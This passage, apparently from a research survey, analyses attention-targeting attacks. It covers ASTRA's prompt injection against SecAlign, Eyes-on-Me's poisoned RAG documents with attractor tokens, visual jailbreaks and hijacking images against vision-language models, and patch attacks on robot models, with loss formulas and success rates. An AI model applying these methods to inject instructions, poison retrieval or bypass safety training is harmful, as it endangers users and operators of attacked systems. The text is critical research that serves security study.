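The gradients made little difference. With one run per example, GCG's best loss was on average 0.7 higher (worse) than the random search's. With five runs averaged per example, it was 0.2 lower, with a standard error of about 0.35. GCG may therefore still have a modest advantage, plausibly up to about 0.9, which would make the target text about 2.5 times as likely. Chance variation between runs had a much larger effect. With one run per example, the difference between the two searches had a standard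 deviation of 8.4, equivalent to a factor of several thousand in the probability of the target.

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in a token's vector, but swapping a token replaces the whole vector. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the output-likelihood loss is too irregular for its gradients to predict the effect of a swap, so they propose a loss based on attention. But they did not repeat the comparison with that loss, so they haven't shown that its gradients predict the effect any better. The attention loss could also help because it is easier to lower by trial and error.

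### Heads that affect the target text

Their attack, ASTRA, builds on the observation that a model would readily follow the injected instruction if there were nothing else in its input. The attacker therefore surrounds the instruction with tokens that draw attention to it. Write J for the tokens of the injected instruction and n for the position from which the model predicts the next token. The loss is

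$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} w^{lh}\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} \alpha^{lh}_{nj}\Big)$$

summed over the words of the target text. It reaches zero when every head with a positive weight w attends only to the injected instruction. AttnGCG and GCG-Hij reward attention on the optimised tokens themselves, which are usually gibberish, while ASTRA rewards attention on a readable instruction nearby.

The weights w determine which heads count. ASTRA sets them by measuring how strongly the log probability of the target text y responds to each attention weight at position n:

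$$\text{Sen}^{lh} = \sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial \alpha^{lh}_{nk}}\right|$$

The attack averages this sensitivity over ordinary instruction-following examples, adjusts for their length and sets the weights of most heads to zero. One backward pass per target token measures the sensitivity of every head in the model, so the attacker does not have to switch off a thousand heads one at a time.

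Unlike the Safety Attention Score, this sensitivity takes a head's value vectors into account. A head adds the sum of α·f(x) to the residual stream, so the derivative for token k equals g·f(x_k), where f(x_k) is the token's transformed value vector and g is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the head's output. A head scores highly only if its value vectors point in directions that affect the target text. A head that attends mostly to the system prompt but copies almost no information from it gets a low score.

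The formula also has two weaknesses. It takes absolute values, so a head scores the same whether more attention on the injected instruction would raise or lower the probability of the target. It also treats the attention weights as independent, although they must sum to 1. If every token in the input has a derivative of 0.5, the head gets a high score even though moving attention from one token to another changes nothing, because the gain from one cancels the loss from the other.

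ASTRA uses the attention loss only for the first phase of the search. It then runs ordinary GCG, starting from the tokens that gave the target text the highest probability in that phase. Pandya and colleagues tested five ways of setting the weights: the first layer only, the last layer only, all heads equally, all heads by sensitivity, and only the most sensitive heads. Targeting only the most sensitive heads led to the lowest output loss on both models they tested. They published loss curves for this comparison but no success rates, so it is not clear how many more injections succeeded because of the choice of heads.

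### ASTRA's results

Pandya and colleagues used examples from SecAlign's own evaluation. In these, the injected instruction asks for a fixed word, and the attack succeeds if the answer begins with that word. This criterion avoids the problems of keyword judges, but producing a fixed word is about the simplest goal an attacker could have. The attacker also knows the user's full prompt, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic. The table gives percentage success rates against SecAlign on 40 examples. The first 20 tokens come after the injected instruction, and any others come before it.

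| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 35 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

The July 2025 version summarises these results as 75% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Llama-3-8B, but the first figure is for 20 tokens and the second for 25. With 20 tokens, the number allowed in SecAlign's original tests, ASTRA succeeded on Llama-3-8B only 20% of the time. The same version gives the maximum success rate as 70% in the abstract, 80% in the introduction and 82.5% in the results.

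ASTRA did better than GCG in all eight comparisons, but the size of the gain varied. On Mistral-7B, the gain was 42.5 points with 20 tokens, about four standard errors if the two results are independent, and 12.5 points with 35 tokens, little more than one standard error. On Llama-3-8B, it was less than one standard error with 20 tokens and more than two with 25.

Adding five tokens before the instruction improved plain GCG by 20 to 25 points, so some of SecAlign's apparent robustness came from limiting the attacker to 20 tokens after the instruction. The change gave the attacker both more tokens and a new position, and the results don't separate the two effects.

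ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of model runs, because it has to store and differentiate the attention weights. The memory this requires grows with the square of the input length. Pandya and colleagues drew 50 examples but left out 10 because of hardware limits. Those were probably the longest inputs, so the results may not hold for long documents.

Plain GCG with 20 tokens succeeded against StruQ on 28 of 40 examples for Mistral-7B and 23 of 40 for Llama-3-8B. Pandya and colleagues then ran ASTRA on the failures, and it succeeded on 10 of 12 for Mistral and 8 of 17 for Llama, bringing the combined success rates to 95% and 78%. A second GCG run from new starting tokens would probably have succeeded on some of the same examples, so ASTRA's own contribution is uncertain.

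The December revision of *May I have your Attention?* (2025) extends the attack to SecAlign++, a newer variant of the defence, and reports success rates of up to 85–95% on unseen prompts. Attacking unseen prompts is harder than tailoring tokens to a known one, so this is a more practical threat. These rates are not directly comparable with the 75% and 57%, which come from attacks on known prompts.

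### Heads whose attention tracks success

The third approach comes from attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using a collection of documents. A retriever picks the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query, and a generator writes an answer from them. An attacker who can add a document to the collection, for example by editing a wiki page, must get the retriever to select that document and the generator to follow the instruction inside it.

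Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes-on-Me*, built such a document from two parts. One contains bait for the retriever, a passage about a chosen topic, and the other contains an instruction for the generator. Each is surrounded by a few optimised tokens called attractors, whose only purpose is to draw attention to the text between them. The loss is the negative of the attention that this text J receives in a chosen set of heads H*:

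$$L = -\sum_{(l,h) \in H^*}\sum_{j \in J} \alpha^{lh}_{i^* j}$$

Here i* is the position whose final state produces the output, such as the class token in a retriever or the last prompt token in a generator. Because the loss measures attention rather than a particular output, the attacker can reuse the attractors with new bait or a new instruction. The attractors took five minutes to optimise once, whereas Phantom, an earlier attack on RAG, needed five minutes for every new topic. However, when Chen and colleagues replaced the topic in a finished document with another, the success rate ranged from 28% to 100%.

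To choose the heads, Chen and colleagues took a single query and document and optimised attractors from many starting points. They recorded each head's attention on the enclosed text and measured the attacker's success, using similarity to the query for the retriever and the log probability of the first target word for the generator. They kept only the heads whose attention correlated strongly with success. Heads in the same layer could differ greatly. In layer 14 of Gemma-2B, the rank correlation was 0.95 for one head and −0.52 for another.

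Their tests gave the clearest evidence that head selection matters. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded on one topic with one retriever and one generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Heads in the loss | Retriever heads | Generator heads | Success with template bait | Success with model-written bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlations only | 9 | 15 | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Slightly lower threshold | 17 | 35 | 44.6% | 64.0% |
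| Lower still | 18 | 55 | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| Strong negative correlations | 12 | 24 | 4.7% | 12.6% |

Adding 20 generator heads and one retriever head to the best set cut success by almost two thirds, a much larger effect than Srivastava and Panda saw when they moved from selected heads to all heads. The negatively correlated heads are a useful control, because applying the loss to a similar number of them did not work even though their correlations were strong. But all the figures come from one topic and one pair of small models.

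### The gain from attractors in poisoned documents

Chen and colleagues report that their attack raised the average success rate from 21.9% to 57.8% across 18 combinations of three question sets, two retrievers and three generators. For each combination, they added one malicious document to a collection of 1,000. An attempt counted as successful if the retriever ranked the document in its top five and the generator then followed the document's instruction.

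The 57.8% agrees with the detailed results, but the 21.9% matches none of the methods in them:

| Document | Average success over 18 settings |
|---|---|
| Adapted GCG | 7.7% |
| Phantom | 14.6% |
| Model-written bait without attractors | 26.4% |
| Template bait with attractors | 31.2% |
| Model-written bait with attractors | 57.8% |

The most informative comparison is between 26.4% and 57.8%, because both documents contain bait written by a language model and only the second has attractors. However, the 26.4% baseline seems to consist of three measurements rather than 18. The published rates for bait without attractors are 17.12%, 36.01% and 26.06% for the three generators, and each generator's rate is identical across all three sets of questions and both retrievers. Independent tests would be unlikely to give exactly the same result six times. With attractors, the success rate in individual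 settings ranged from 26% to 88%.

Much of the gain may also come from the retriever. On Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues tested the generator separately on cases where the retriever had already found the document. With a warning in the prompt as a defence, the model obeyed 88.6% of the time without attractors and 85.7% with them. Without attractors, the whole attack succeeded on this generator only 17% of the time. If the generator obeyed about as often in the main test, most of the failures must have happened during retrieval, where attractors could help most. But when random noise disrupted the text, attractors raised the rate at which the generator obeyed from 72.8% to 84.6%.

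In the transfer tests, attractors optimised on one small generator succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on other models, including the closed models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Chen and colleagues started with five of their most successful documents. They also did not test the same instructions without attractors, so the instructions alone might have worked nearly as well.

The attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. In one setting with attractors and template bait, the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time when the goal was to produce a fixed opening sentence, 19.4% when it was to ask for the user's age and 4.0% when it was to insert a web address. With bait written by a language model, these figures rose to 65.8%, 28.2% and 9.7%. The average of 57.8% is therefore for the easiest of the three goals. Competition from genuine documents also makes the attack harder. With template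 bait, the retriever selected the malicious document 85% of the time for the rarest topics but only 3% for the most common ones.

### What each rule needs and misses

The three rules differ in how much the attacker has to compute and in what the resulting scores mean.

| Rule | Attack | What the attacker computes | Depends on the target text | Distinguishes helpful from harmful attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
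| Attention mass on the system prompt | Attention Redistribution Attack | Attention weights on sample requests | No | No |
| Gradient sensitivity | ASTRA | Gradients on sample inputs | Yes | No |
| Correlation with success | Eyes-on-Me | Attention and results over repeated searches | For the generator | Yes |

Attention mass takes the least compute to measure, since it requires only ordinary model runs, and one ranking can serve many requests. But it doesn't account for the value vectors, and it picks out heads that attend to the system prompt for any reason. Comparing inputs with and without an attack would be more specific. *Attention Tracker*, a method for detecting prompt injections, does this by selecting heads whose attention shifts from the original instruction to the injected one. This rule would exclude heads whose attention stays on the system prompt whether or not the attack succeeds.

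Gradient sensitivity accounts for the value vectors and for each head's effect on later layers. However, it measures the effect of tiny changes on clean inputs, while an attack makes large changes that also alter the heads in later layers. A head that hardly matters on clean inputs might become important once the attack has changed the heads in earlier layers.

Correlation measures heads during an attack, so it can detect such changes. But it requires many searches, and it can't show which heads cause the attack to succeed. If two heads shift together and only one affects the output, both will correlate with success. Correlation can also miss a head whose attention happened to vary little during the searches, even if changing that attention would have a large effect. Chen and colleagues chose their heads using only one query and one document, although those heads were also useful on other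 data.

All three rules measure attention only from the output positions or from the single position that produces the output, so they miss heads that act earlier, such as those that carry information from the system prompt to the words of the request. An output position can then pick up that information from the request without attending to the system prompt. ASTRA and Eyes-on-Me also work best with a model that has one clear output position. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker on retrievers that average the vectors of all tokens.

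None of the three teams tried another team's rule, so their success rates don't show which rule chooses the best heads. A fair test would run the same attack on the same model and prompts with each rule, and with equally large sets of random heads. An attention loss can work without head selection, since GCG-Hij includes every head in most layers and still improved on GCG when a separate team tested it.

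## Image perturbations that redirect attention in multimodal models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by feeding the picture and the question to a language model. An attacker who controls the picture can therefore change attention inside the language model without choosing tokens one at a time. Most research on multimodal attacks uses this route. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video.

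Three recent attacks include the language model's attention weights in their loss. Two attacks on robots optimise other quantities, but at least one still shifts attention.

### Image and text in one sequence

An image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the picture into vectors. A smaller network called a projector maps these into the space of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them alongside the words. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 image tokens, Qwen-VL with 256 and MiniGPT-4 with 32. A typical sequence starts with system instructions and role markers (tokens that label who is speaking), followed by the image, the question and the answer.

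The keys and values of the image tokens depend on the pixels, so noise in the image can change both how strongly later tokens attend to the image and what information they receive from it. The question comes after the image, so noise can also change the question's vectors from the second layer on. The causal mask prevents noise from changing the vectors of the prefix, which comes before the image.

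There is plenty of attention to take from the text. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, measured where LLaVA-1.5's answer tokens attend when the image is clean. The prefix received 34.2% of the attention and the image only 8.9%, although the image has far more tokens. If noise raises every image logit by Δ and leaves the other logits alone, the image's share of a head's attention rises from p to

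$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

If the attention logit of every image token rose by 3, a head that gave the image 8.9% of its attention would give it 66%. No single image token has to stand out, because the logits of hundreds can rise together.

Pixels are also much easier to search than tokens. A 336-by-336 colour image contains 338,688 numbers, and a noise limit of 16/255 lets most of them take any of 33 values. These values are close enough together that an attacker can treat pixels as continuous and adjust them all at once with PGD, whereas GCG changes one token at a time. An attention loss adds little computation to each PGD step, although Li and colleagues had to turn off FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention, because it does not store the attention weights.

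### One image that forces the same answer to many questions

A standard image attack uses PGD with an output-likelihood loss to make one reply likely for one picture and one question. It often fails when the user asks a different question. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why by examining attention in InternVL-2.5. During optimization, some heads in the middle layers shifted their attention from the text to the image, although the loss did not directly reward this. These heads kept attending to the image in an example where the picture also worked with a new question, but the pattern broke down in an example where it failed.

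Their attack therefore rewards this pattern directly. For each token i of the desired reply, it compares the average attention weight on an image token with the average weight on a question token, and penalises the head if the ratio is below a set multiple r:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{(l,h)\in S}\;\sum_{i\in Y} \max\!\Big(0,\; r - \frac{\bar\alpha^{lh}_{i,\text{img}}}{\bar\alpha^{lh}_{i,\text{txt}} + \tau}\Big)^{2}$$

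Here Y is the reply, S is the set of heads in the loss, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attack adds this term to the output-likelihood loss. Once a head reaches the required ratio, its penalty is zero, so the search stops optimizing that head's ratio.

The loss compares averages per token, which makes it stricter than it looks. With 256 image tokens and 16 question tokens, equal averages already give the image 94% of the attention that the two groups share. The ratio also has a convenient property. Both averages have the same softmax denominator, which cancels (if τ is ignored):

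$$\frac{\bar\alpha_{i,\text{img}}}{\bar\alpha_{i,\text{txt}}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I} e^{b_{ij}}}{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j\in Q} e^{b_{ij}}}$$

where I is the set of image tokens and Q the set of question tokens. Attention on other tokens has no effect on the ratio. A head that gives 98% of its attention to a sink can meet the requirement by dividing the other 2% in the right proportion.

Such a head could still serve the attacker, because the main aim is to make the question matter less. Wang and colleagues support this with an approximate bound. Let m(q) be the logit of the desired next token minus the logit of its strongest rival when the question is q. Changing the question to q′ then changes this margin by at most

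$$|m(q') - m(q)| \;\le\; C \sum_{j \in Q} \alpha_{ij}$$

for some constant C. The less the reply attends to the question, the less a new question can change the reply. But the bound rests on a linear approximation and counts only direct attention to the question. Information about the question can also reach the reply through chat-template tokens that come after it.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 pictures with harmless questions and five target replies, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." They limited the noise to 16/255 and counted a success only if the model's reply matched the target exactly, so the result does not depend on a judge. The table gives the percentage success rates for the question used in the search, for rewordings of it and for unrelated questions. PGD here uses only the output loss.

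| Model | Same question, PGD | Same question, Attention Hijacking | Reworded, PGD | Reworded, Attention Hijacking | Unrelated, PGD | Unrelated, Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 98.0 | 52.0 | 86.0 | 23.8 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8 | 97.8 | 34.1 | 97.1 | 3.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 | 88.0 | 12.2 | 79.0 | 1.6 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4 | 98.0 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 29.6 | 64.5 |

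A better optimiser is enough for an attack to succeed on the original question. VMA, an earlier attack that uses the Adam optimiser and no attention term, reached 98.8% on LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6% on Qwen2.5-VL, but it never exceeded 9% on unrelated questions.

Attention Hijacking differs from PGD in other ways too. It shrinks the step size as the search proceeds, uses momentum and optimises on two rewordings along with the original question. A test on InternVL-2.5 with one target reply separates these changes from the attention term:

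| Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.0 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| PGD with rewordings in the search | 85.0 | 30.4 | 12.2 |
| Attention Hijacking without the attention term | 100.0 | 90.7 | 14.0 |
| Attention Hijacking without the rewordings | 100.0 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| Full attack | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, so the term accounts for nearly all of the gain on those questions. This effect is too large to be due to chance, and it is far larger than the effect of attention terms in the jailbreak searches over text. On reworded questions, most of the gain comes from better optimisation.

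The form of the attention loss also matters. Raising the ratio without a stopping point gave 93.3% on unrelated questions, and requiring a fixed difference between the two averages gave 73.0%. Pushing attention towards an even spread over all image tokens gave 20.0%, barely more than using no attention loss. An even spread is a much stricter requirement than a high average, and it may have prevented the search from finding image features that produce the reply.

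The choice of heads mattered less. The attack applied the loss to a random minority of heads in every layer. When Wang and colleagues applied the loss to one layer at a time, the early and middle layers generally gave better results on new questions than the late ones, perhaps because an early change can affect every later layer.

Even with noise limited to 4/255 rather than 16/255, the attack succeeded on 73.6% of unrelated questions for InternVL-2.5. JPEG compression reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 62.0%, and cropping reduced it to 74.0%. The same method also produced false answers. When the target reply was that the image contained nothing, one picture misled the model on 95.6% of new questions about it, compared with 39.6% for the best attack without an attention term and 22% without noise.

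An image made for one model rarely worked on another, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target. The newest of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, was released in early 2025.

### Drawing attention away from the prefix

*Seeing No Evil* uses a similar shift for jailbreaks. Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model keeps consulting its prefix while it writes, and that it may fail to refuse if it stops doing so. Their loss lowers the attention mass on the prefix and raises the mass on the image:

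$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + w_1 A_{\text{prefix}} - w_2 A_{\text{img}}$$

Each A is the attention mass averaged over the reply's tokens and all heads in the last few layers. The second term is called suppression and the third anchoring. The two overlap because an image that receives nearly all the attention leaves little for the prefix. One optimised image works for many harmful requests.

The attack succeeded on 94.4% of AdvBench requests on Qwen-VL with noise of up to 32/255. VAE-JB, which uses only the output loss, reached 68.8% with the same number of steps. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded on 77.5% to 84.0% of requests across four sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 counted a reply as a success if it was unsafe, whether or not it did what the user asked. This matters because the target texts in the main experiments were hateful statements rather than answers to requests.

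The attack's gains were smaller on MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark, where a different judge was used. On LLaVA-1.5 the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for VAE-JB and 45.8% for BAP, another visual jailbreak. BAP did better on four of the 13 topics, including health and financial advice. On Qwen-VL the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time and BAP only 1.7%, but Li and colleagues used ready-made BAP images that were probably optimised for a different model.

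Li and colleagues argue that suppression and anchoring work together. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by comparing the components and, separately, by searching over the weights of the two terms. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Loss | Comparison of components | Search over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 60.4 | 65.2 |
| Output and suppression | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| Output and anchoring | 61.0 | 61.7 |
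| Output and stronger anchoring | – | 81.2 |
| All three terms | 80.9 | 82.2 |

In the first comparison, the two attention terms together gained 20.5 points, while their separate gains add up to 9.8. But anchoring alone, with a larger weight, came within one point of the full method, so a separate suppression term seems unnecessary if the image draws enough attention.

As with universal suffixes, each rate comes from a single search, so a difference of a few points is not enough to rank similar settings. In a third test, on the choice of layers, what appear to be the same settings gave 72.7% instead of 80.9% or 82.2%. The gain of about 20 points over the output loss is larger than this variation.

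The attention measurements support the general direction of the shift but not its exact size. The table shows what share of the reply's attention goes to each part of the input in LLaVA-1.5.

| Image | Prefix | Image tokens | Question | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.342 | 0.089 | 0.156 | – |
| VAE-JB | 0.601 | 0.160 | 0.149 | 56.5% |
| Seeing No Evil | 0.061 | 0.805 | 0.144 | 75.0% |

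The attention shares in the last row add up to 1.01, which is impossible for separate groups of tokens, and some of the published percentage changes do not match the shares. Even so, attention to the prefix clearly fell by more than half, while attention to the question fell only slightly. Higher image logits alone would have reduced both in the same proportion, so the noise must have changed other logits too, unless averaging over heads hides the pattern.

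The VAE-JB row does not fit the theory well. That attack nearly doubled attention on the prefix and still succeeded more than half the time, so a jailbreak can succeed without reducing attention on the prefix.

Li and colleagues also measured what they call gradient conflict, in which a change that would make the target text more likely would also strongly raise attention on the prefix. This occurred in 20% of VAE-JB's steps and in 11% of steps with the attention terms. They interpret the conflict as resistance from the model's safety mechanism, but it directly shows only that reducing the output loss sometimes increases the suppression loss. That would also happen if the prefix helped the model produce fluent text of any kind.

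The prefix in these models is not mainly safety instructions, either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL rely mostly on role markers, whereas InternVL2 has an explicit system prompt. They argue that role markers also carry learned habits such as refusal. This is plausible, but some of the lost attention may have come from the attention sink on the first token, which is part of the prefix.

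To test the role of attention more directly, Li and colleagues kept the adversarial image and added a constant to the prefix's attention logits while Qwen-VL answered 50 requests. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 76% with the smallest constant, 84% with the middle one, and 26% with the largest. The largest constant also shortened the replies, so it may have weakened the attack partly by disrupting the model's writing. Adding the same constant to other tokens' attention logits would help rule this out.

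The attack is fragile under ordinary image processing. On Qwen-VL, light JPEG compression cut its success rate from 92% to 6%, and slight blurring cut it to 9%. VAE-JB was just as fragile, so the attention terms did not make the noise more robust to these changes.

### Creating sinks to cause false descriptions

The third attack has no target text. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to make models describe objects, attributes and relationships that are not in the picture, while still writing fluently. Their attack relies on attention sinks in the model's reply, often at a comma, a full stop or a word with little meaning.

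Wang and colleagues found that captions tend to become less accurate after a sink token. A model first describes the picture, then adds trivial details, general impressions and guesses. The training examples for these models have the same structure. CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between a sentence's embedding and the picture's, fell after the sink. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sink collects an incomplete summary of the input, and that later words rely on this summary instead of the picture. This differs from the usual explanation of sinks on the first token, whose value vector is nearly zero.

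At each step of the attack, the model writes a caption for the current image. The attack then finds the caption token s whose middle-layer state is most similar to the average state of the input, and treats it as the best candidate for a sink. A cross-entropy loss raises the attention that later caption tokens pay to it:

$$L_{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log \alpha_{is}$$

where the sum covers the n caption tokens from s onward. A second term makes the candidate's state more like the average input state, up to a set limit. The logarithm avoids the tiny gradients of Patch-Fool's loss on the weights, because the gradient with respect to the logit of s is −(1 − α), which is largest when α is small.

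Wang and colleagues limited the noise to 2/255, 5/255 or 8/255 and tested four models. GPT-4 compared each caption with human annotations of the image and marked false sentences and words. The table shows the percentage of sentences and words that GPT-4 marked as false on clean images, then the largest increase in percentage points across the three noise limits.

| Model | False sentences, clean | Largest increase | False words, clean | Largest increase |
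|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 5.5 | 64.9 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 5.5 | 71.7 | 4.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 4.9 | 53.2 | 6.0 |

The study's best-known figures, increases of up to 10.90 percentage points in false sentences and 12.74 in false words, come from images optimised on LLaVA-1.5 and shown to Shikra, rather than from these direct attacks. That was the best of 12 pairings between different models. Across all 12, the increases averaged 4.0 points for sentences and 5.4 for words.

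The share of false words can also rise because captions get shorter. On LLaVA-1.5, the average caption shrank from 116 words to between 97 and 108. Captions contained fewer false words on average at all three noise limits, even when their share rose.

The baseline was random noise, which usually had little effect but sometimes matched the attack. At a limit of 2/255, random noise raised the share of false sentences from MiniGPT-4 by 5.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the attack. On InstructBLIP at 5/255, random noise raised the share of false words by 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the attack. As with *Corrupting Attention*, a stronger control would be noise of the same size optimised without an attention term, for example to disturb the image embeddings.

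The attack increased the share of false sentences most on MiniGPT-4 with OPERA, a decoding method that penalises attention sinks to reduce false descriptions. The share rose from 43.7% to 60.8%, which roughly cancelled OPERA's benefit. On LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, the largest increase was 5.6 points.

### Robot attacks that optimise something else

Vision-language-action models extend the same design to robots, producing movements from camera images and a written instruction. An adversarial patch in the camera's view can make the robot fail its task. The model's attention maps may then look like the result of an attack on attention, even if the loss used to make the patch had no attention term.

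The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), from Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, is an example. Its loss uses only embeddings. One term pushes the embeddings of the image patches away from their clean values. The other changes how similar they are to the embeddings of the instruction's words:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|$$

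Here p and p′ are the clean and attacked embeddings of the N image patches, and w are the embeddings of the M words. EDPA is neither attention-targeting nor attention-guided. The attacker needs the encoders' parameters but not the language model's, so the search could not have computed the language model's attention weights.

Xu and colleagues tested patches covering about 5% of the image on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the percentage of failed tasks, averaged across LIBERO's four task groups.

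| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Each camera view had its own patch. Two earlier attacks that directly targeted OpenVLA's actions caused almost as many failures as EDPA, about 97% on average.

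Xu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's attention from the instruction's words to the image. With a clean image, the words attended to the robot arm and nearby objects. With the EDPA patch in the top left corner, attention in both the first and last layers concentrated on the patch. A random patch left the first layer's pattern largely unchanged.

This shift is a by-product of the embedding loss. In the first layer, the words have the same queries with and without the patch, because no layer has yet mixed in information from the image. The shift there can only come from the image keys, which the model computes from the embeddings that EDPA disturbs. The plots cover a few sampled words and average over all heads, so they illustrate the shift but don't measure how often it occurs. The patch also changes the image values, and either change could have caused the robot to fail.

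*DRIFT* targets a later part of the computation. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked π0 and its successor π0.5, which generate movements by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the current movements. The attack places a patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view and maximises the squared difference between the velocities predicted with and without it at the first step:

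$$L = \big\| v(A^0, o^{+}) - v(A^0, o) \big\|^2$$

where A⁰ is the initial noise, o is the clean observation and o⁺ is the observation with the patch.

With a patch covering 2% of the wrist image, DRIFT made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. EDPA made it fail 25.3% in the same test, even with a patch four times as large in area. Attacking the first three steps together reduced DRIFT's attack success rate to 77.5%, apparently because the gradients from different steps partly cancelled. In five recorded failures, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, long before reaching the object. Without the patch, it closed the gripper at around step 46.

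Tae and Lee also include an attention map for the target object in their supplementary material. The loss does not include attention, so any shift towards the patch would be a by-product, as in EDPA. DRIFT's success shows that an attacker can defeat these models almost completely without optimising attention.

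## Whether the shift in attention causes the change in output

Altering a token changes its value as well as its key, so an attack that moves attention may succeed for another reason. Three claims need separate evidence: correlation (attention shifts when attacks succeed), necessity (an attack fails if something prevents the shift), and sufficiency (the shift would change the output even if nothing else changed). A patch optimized only to change attention in DETR made the detector miss almost everything, but the patch also changed the values, so this result does not establish sufficiency.

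### Attention on the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the last prompt token n pays to the tokens R of the harmful request. For each head, they divided the attention mass on the request during an attack by the mass when the request stands alone:

$$r^{lh} = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha^{lh}_{nj}\ \text{(with the jailbreak text)}}{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha^{lh}_{nj}\ \text{(request alone)}}$$

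They ran GCG on 100 requests and four models, with 60-token suffixes. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same pattern. Some fall is unavoidable, since any added token takes a little attention. If the other logits stayed fixed, the Gemma2-9B ratios would mean that the suffix took about 20% of the median head's attention at the start and 70% at the end.

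Hu and colleagues also examined AutoDAN and a method that fills the prompt with example conversations. Neither method produces a clear sequence of prompts from failure to success, so they took finished jailbreaks and replaced a random share of the added text with the letter "x". The less text they replaced, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. But restoring the text also restores its content, which could cause both trends. The GCG result has the same problem, because the search changes the suffix's content at every step. Comparing successful and failed suffixes after equally long searches would be more informative.

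In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared whole attack methods. They averaged Llama-2 models' attention to each sensitive verb or noun in the prompt, and compared this average with each method's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, attention per sensitive word | Llama-2-7B, success | Llama-2-13B, attention per sensitive word | Llama-2-13B, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
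| PAIR | 0.0096 | 12% | 0.0092 | 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 23% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 28% | 0.0085 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 43% | 0.0072 | 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 65% | 0.0048 | 86% |

The ordering is almost perfect, but it rests on five methods that differ in many ways. Prompt length alone might produce the ordering. The average attention weight per token is about 0.01 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.005 in one of 200. A method that wraps the request in a longer story would therefore score lower even if the model attended no more to the story's tokens than to the request's. The success rates are also uncertain. For ReNeLLM on Llama-2-7B, Pu and colleagues report 43% in this comparison, 64.2% in their main results and 84.2% in their tests of defences. The last figure would put ReNeLLM ahead of BaitAttack and disrupt the ordering.

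Comparing individual attempts avoids some of these problems. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines 100 attempts, 42 of them successful, on models that write out their reasoning. In the successful attempts, harmful words in the prompt received less attention and harmful words in the reasoning received more. Success could itself cause part of this difference, because a model that has begun to comply writes different reasoning and then attends to it.

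Outputs can also differ when attention is nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines ordinary instructions, rather than attacks, that tell a model not to use a particular word. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, the word's mention in the instruction received an attention mass of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way.

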